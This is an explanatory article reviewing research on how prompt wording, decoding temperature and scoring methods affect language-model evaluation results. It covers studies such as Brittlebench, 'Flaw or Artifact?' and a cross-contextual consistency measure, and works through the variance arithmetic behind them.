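*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that the decoding method mattered more than the prompt. In its experiments, a model rephrased a sentence, then rephrased its own output, repeating this 50 times. With greedy decoding, the text usually settled into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

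One experiment compared two rephrasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini, each with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised the number of distinct sentences much more than switching prompts did. With sampling, a chain of 50 rounds of rephrasing contained between 24 and 31 distinct sentences on average, depending on the source of the text.

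Comparing two similar prompts can't establish that prompts generally matter less than decoding. Geng and colleagues also found that alternating between prompts during a chain produced more distinct sentences than using one prompt throughout, much as mixing paraphrases did in the survey experiment.

The count of distinct sentences also treats "begin" and "start" as different, so decoding may have changed the wording a lot and the meaning only a little. Each round starts from the previous output, so small changes can accumulate, unlike in runs that all start from the same prompt.

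### Why the shares differ

The share of variance that comes from the prompt's wording depends on the temperature, the set of wordings, the task and what the evaluator measures, so it can differ even for the same model.

The symptom example shows how much temperature alone can matter. Suppose a single token decides between A and B, and their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of A, original | Probability of A, rewording | Variance between wordings | Variance within wordings | Wording's share |
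|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 4% |

The model and the two prompts are the same in every row, but the wording's share ranges from 4% to 100%.

The share of variance attributed to the prompt can depend heavily on which wordings are tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, across four versions of the prompt. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before they gave an answer. Including that version and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

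Differences between tasks can be equally large. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that use a series of images to score progress on a task described in words. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction and 0.09 across repeated calls. Squared, these are variances of roughly 0.27 and 0.01, so nearly all the variation came from the wording. For safety ratings, by contrast, Messing found that prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, while the choice of judge model contributed 43.8%.

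Averaging over repeated runs also changes the shares, because it reduces sampling noise but not the effect of the wording. If an evaluator in the symptom example picks one of the two wordings at random and averages ten answers to it, the wording contributes 0.04 to the variance of that average and sampling contributes 0.021. The wording's share is then 66%, compared with 16% for a single answer.

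The wording can therefore account for a larger share of the variance in one model than in another even when both are equally sensitive to it. In the earlier example, the recommended wait shifts by two days for both models, but repeated answers have a standard deviation of one day for the first model and four days for the second. If a rewording causes the shift, the variance between wordings is 1 for both models, but the variance within each wording is 1 for the first and 16 for the second. The wording's share is then 50% for the first model and 6% for the second. An evaluator comparing models should report the variances themselves, along with the temperature, the wordings and the number of runs.

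## Are models sensitive to wording, or is the scoring at fault?

Researchers have repeatedly found that rewording a prompt can change a model's test score by tens of percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work. It cites Mizrahi and colleagues, who ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing changed which models scored highest. It also cites Cao and colleagues, who found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 55% with its best prompt and 9% with its worst.

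A fall like this could mean that the model gave worse answers, or that it gave equally good answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the second explanation accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. Romanou and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *Brittlebench*, where even leading commercial models lose several points when the questions contain typos.

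### Scoring the same models twice

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and three commercial ones, including GPT-4.1-mini. They used six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and greedy decoding. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions and the format of the options, for example by labelling the options with letters or numbers.

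They then scored each model in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method takes the option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. For questions about stories, it counts the words that the answer shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years". The second method used a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether the written answer matched the reference.

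On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
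| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The judge's rankings on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were still far from stable. But with only four models, the correlation between rankings falls from 1 to 0.8 if just two adjacent models swap places. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 and Ministral averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, and each model's accuracy varied by about one point between templates, so they could easily swap places.

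Conventional scoring doesn't always exaggerate sensitivity. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the scoring program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The program's rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both.

The improvement also doesn't seem limited to recent models. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

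However, the multiple-choice comparison changes both the scorer and what is scored. The conventional method uses the probabilities of the options, while the judge evaluates the model's written answer. If a template leads a model to begin its reply with "I have chosen option", the letter of the right option may have a low probability as the first token even though the model goes on to give it. The result therefore shows that option probabilities are a poor guide to written answers, but not that the probabilities are stable.

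*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also finds that scoring by probability depends on how the options are phrased. Its method, scoring each option by the best of several paraphrases, narrowed the gaps studied on ARC by 1.5 to 2.5 points. For open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the method also narrowed gaps between English and Spanish versions of the tests.

Judge models can be unstable too. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results hardly changed for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Most of Gemini's apparent sensitivity may therefore have come from the judge.

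### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues changed the questions as well as the text around them. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with four groups of perturbations:

- word-level edits, such as typos, missing common words and extra spaces;
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt;
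- augmentation, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, on average, under the most damaging perturbation in each group.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
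| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline drop of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and it improved the scores of both Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

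Hua and colleagues' templates are closest to the paraphrases and augmentations, so both studies find that such rewording has little effect on average accuracy for most models. The studies disagree more about perturbations that Hua and colleagues didn't test.

GPT-5 fits this pattern less well. It lost at least 3.5 points under every perturbation except padding, even when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation. A lucky score on the original questions is unlikely to explain these losses, because GPT-5 scored about the same on the three padded versions (73.2% to 74.8%) as on the originals (74.0%). The size of the effect is uncertain because it varied widely between benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points for the paraphrase loss. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and its results might differ with more.

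Both commercial models date from 2025, and neither study covers models released in late 2026.

By default, the word-level edits gave each word a 50% chance of being selected for typos, which is far more than most users would make. To check that the questions still had the same answers, three experts examined 35 examples for each combination of benchmark and high-risk edit, and a judge model examined 100. The judge found that the edit had changed or removed crucial information in only 5 of 2,400 cases, for example by splitting "greater than". It agreed with the experts 94% of the time.

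This check shows that the questions were still answerable, but they may have been harder to read. People might also make more mistakes on a question with typos in half its words, so some of the loss could come from the harder task rather than a weakness specific to models.

### What "half of the variance" means

Romanou and colleagues also used the law of total variance to estimate how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from the prompt. Their version separates the question D from the perturbation P, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

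Var(Y) = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] ) + E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ].

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easier than others, and the second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under some perturbations but not others. The second term made up about half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because each condition was run only once.

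The prompt's share of the variance can be about one half even when the answers to only 10% of the questions change, because the share also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the questions right and gets the other 10% right under half of the perturbations. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The questions whose answers change contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53% of the total. Now suppose a weaker model is always right on 50% of the questions, always wrong on 40%, and right under half of the perturbations on the remaining 10%. Just as many of its answers change, but the prompt's share is only 10%, because the total variance is now 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

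The ranking result may also be less dramatic than it sounds. A single perturbation changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, but this includes cases where only two nearly equal models swapped places. With six models, such a swap gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, but it fell to 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, so padding did more than swap a few closely matched models.

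### How much of the loss is unreadable answers?

*Brittlebench* doesn't rule out the problem that Hua and colleagues describe. Its prompts let the model reason freely but require it to put its chosen letter inside a particular tag, and the scoring program reads only the tag's contents. If a perturbation makes the model omit the tag, a correct answer counts as wrong.

Scoring failures probably explain a large part of the biggest drops. Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.5% on the original questions and 21.9% when they were put in quotation marks. With worked examples added to the prompt, the scores were 33.1% and 10.7%. A model that was only confused should still score about 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, so a score of 10.7% suggests that the scoring program found no usable answer in many of the replies.

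The results for school mathematics problems raise the same suspicion. Before any perturbation, Qwen3 32B scored 65% in *Brittlebench* and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54%. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, which treats equivalent forms of a number as the same answer, Qwen3 32B scored 94% on a sample from the same mathematics benchmark, and even the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 78%. The prompts also differed, but *Brittlebench* may well have marked many correct answers wrong. Padding the prompts in *Brittlebench* then lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 45 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 5.

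Part of the accuracy loss remains when unreadable answers are left out. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions where they couldn't extract an answer. Typos, missing common words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. In the main results, these edits lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, though the two analyses seem to weight the benchmarks differently. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

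In programming, a strict scorer can be right to reject an answer that looks nearly correct. Word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's success rate on one set of programming problems from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that models copied the damaged words into their code, for example writing "numbe r" instead of "number". A lenient judge might recognise the intended logic, but the program wouldn't run.

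Rescoring the saved replies from *Brittlebench* with a judge model would show how much of each drop comes from the format. The comparison would be cleaner than Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment because both scorers would grade the same text.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Even with good scoring, a model's average score can stay stable while its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues asked three students to mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 52% for GPQA. Correctness therefore depended on the template for 27% of the questions, although Hua and colleagues take the overall rate as evidence that templates hardly matter.

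These marks also make the two studies easier to compare. Hua and colleagues report the agreement between templates as Fleiss' kappa, which for right-or-wrong marks can be converted into the prompt's share of the variance. With 12 templates, the share is (1 − kappa) × 11/12, so their values of 0.67 to 0.79 for individual benchmarks correspond to shares of 19% to 30%. Romanou and colleagues report a similar share for commercial models, just over a quarter. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different models, questions and perturbations. Even so, Hua and colleagues call sensitivity largely an artefact, while their own data, marked by people rather than a rigid program, contain evidence of sensitivity on much the same scale.

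*Same Question, Different Answers* finds the same pattern in 13 models. Its paraphrases had to pass checks by both a judge model and an entailment model, and people confirmed that 92% to 98% of them asked exactly the same thing. With deterministic decoding, average accuracy usually changed by less than five points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers took the most common result across wordings. Yet these two results differed for 13.9% of the questions, and 29.7% had conflicting results across wordings.

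The study counts wrong answers and refusals separately, so some of those changes were between the two. The results still show that stable accuracy is weak evidence of stable answers, but because decoding was deterministic, we can't tell from them how often a user who gets sampled answers would notice a difference.

The studies therefore partly address different questions. Someone choosing between two models may need only average accuracy, which usually stays similar when the prompt is paraphrased, provided the scoring is careful. But anyone relying on a single answer needs to know whether rewording the prompt would change it.

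### From correctness to meaning

A correctness score can miss large changes in meaning. Suppose the right advice is to see a doctor today, but the model outputs "wait a few days" under one prompt and "take a double dose of painkillers" under another. Both answers are wrong, so the correctness score doesn't change. Two correct answers can also differ in ways that matter, for example if only one warns about a side effect.

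A correctness score can miss many changes in a model's answers. If a model picks at random among four options on a multiple-choice test, two of its answers to the same question differ 75% of the time but differ in correctness only 37.5% of the time. The score therefore misses half of the changes, those from one wrong answer to another. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses such changes and may underestimate sensitivity as a result.

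Li and colleagues compare the answers themselves. Their method, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift, measures the cosine distance between the answers' embeddings. They used ten tasks, temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3, and three sentence encoders. The average distance ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, a small model without instruction training. Mistral 7B averaged 0.43, nearly the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

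The models are old, and the distances include ordinary variation between runs, which must be considerable at a temperature of 1.3. Li and colleagues tested for significance with the Kruskal-Wallis test, whose statistic grows as the differences between groups become clearer. For the medium-sized models, the statistic was 8 to 22 at the low temperature, depending on the encoder, and 97 to 112 at the high one. The models may therefore have differed mainly in how much their answers varied with sampling, rather than in how they responded to rewording.

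Some of the rewordings also changed the tone of the request or put it in a new scenario, either of which could justify a different style of answer. Li and colleagues say their method measures the style of the answers, not their content. A high score is therefore a reason to read the answers, but it doesn't show that the advice or facts have changed.

A better-controlled design comes from Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, which introduces a measure called cross-contextual consistency. They leave the question as it is and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. Before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they add that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They collect 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to versions with added sentences, all at a temperature of 1. The score is

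C3 = 1 − D( P(Y | x), P^E(Y | x) ),

where P(Y | x) is the distribution of answers to the original prompt x, P^E(Y | x) is the average distribution over the set E of added sentences, and D is a distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, D is based on maximum mean discrepancy. A score of 1 means that the added sentences made no measurable difference.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the sentences were neutral by counting the correct answers that 26 models, including GPT-5, gave to a set of statistics questions with and without the sentences. The differences were centred near zero for every model, so the sentences did not generally help or mislead the models, though an individual sentence could have done either.

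They then tested whether consistent answers were more likely to be correct. The table shows the average AUROC for 16 models, with self-consistency for comparison. Self-consistency measures how often answers to the unchanged prompt agree.

| Benchmark | Self-consistency | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.722 |
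| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Statistics questions (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.597 |

C3 did better on every benchmark, so the reaction to an irrelevant sentence seems to provide some information that repeating the prompt doesn't. But the gains are modest, and on the statistics questions both measures were only slightly better than chance. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the discrepancy with a simpler comparison between the two sets of answers. Such a comparison can also pick up baseline variation, which predicts errors on its own. Comparing the original answers with a second set of 30 from the same prompt would help separate this variation from the reaction to the irrelevant sentence.

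C3 is also high on questions that models consistently get wrong, which lowers its AUROC but is no fault in a measure of drift.

Measuring a model's choices can avoid the question of whether its answers are correct. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes situations in which two things need attention and asks the model which it would deal with first. In one, rain is falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers paraphrased 262 prompts, ran each paraphrase four times on four models, and found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. They warn that this result covers only the rewordings they tested. Opposite changes could also cancel out in the overall rate.
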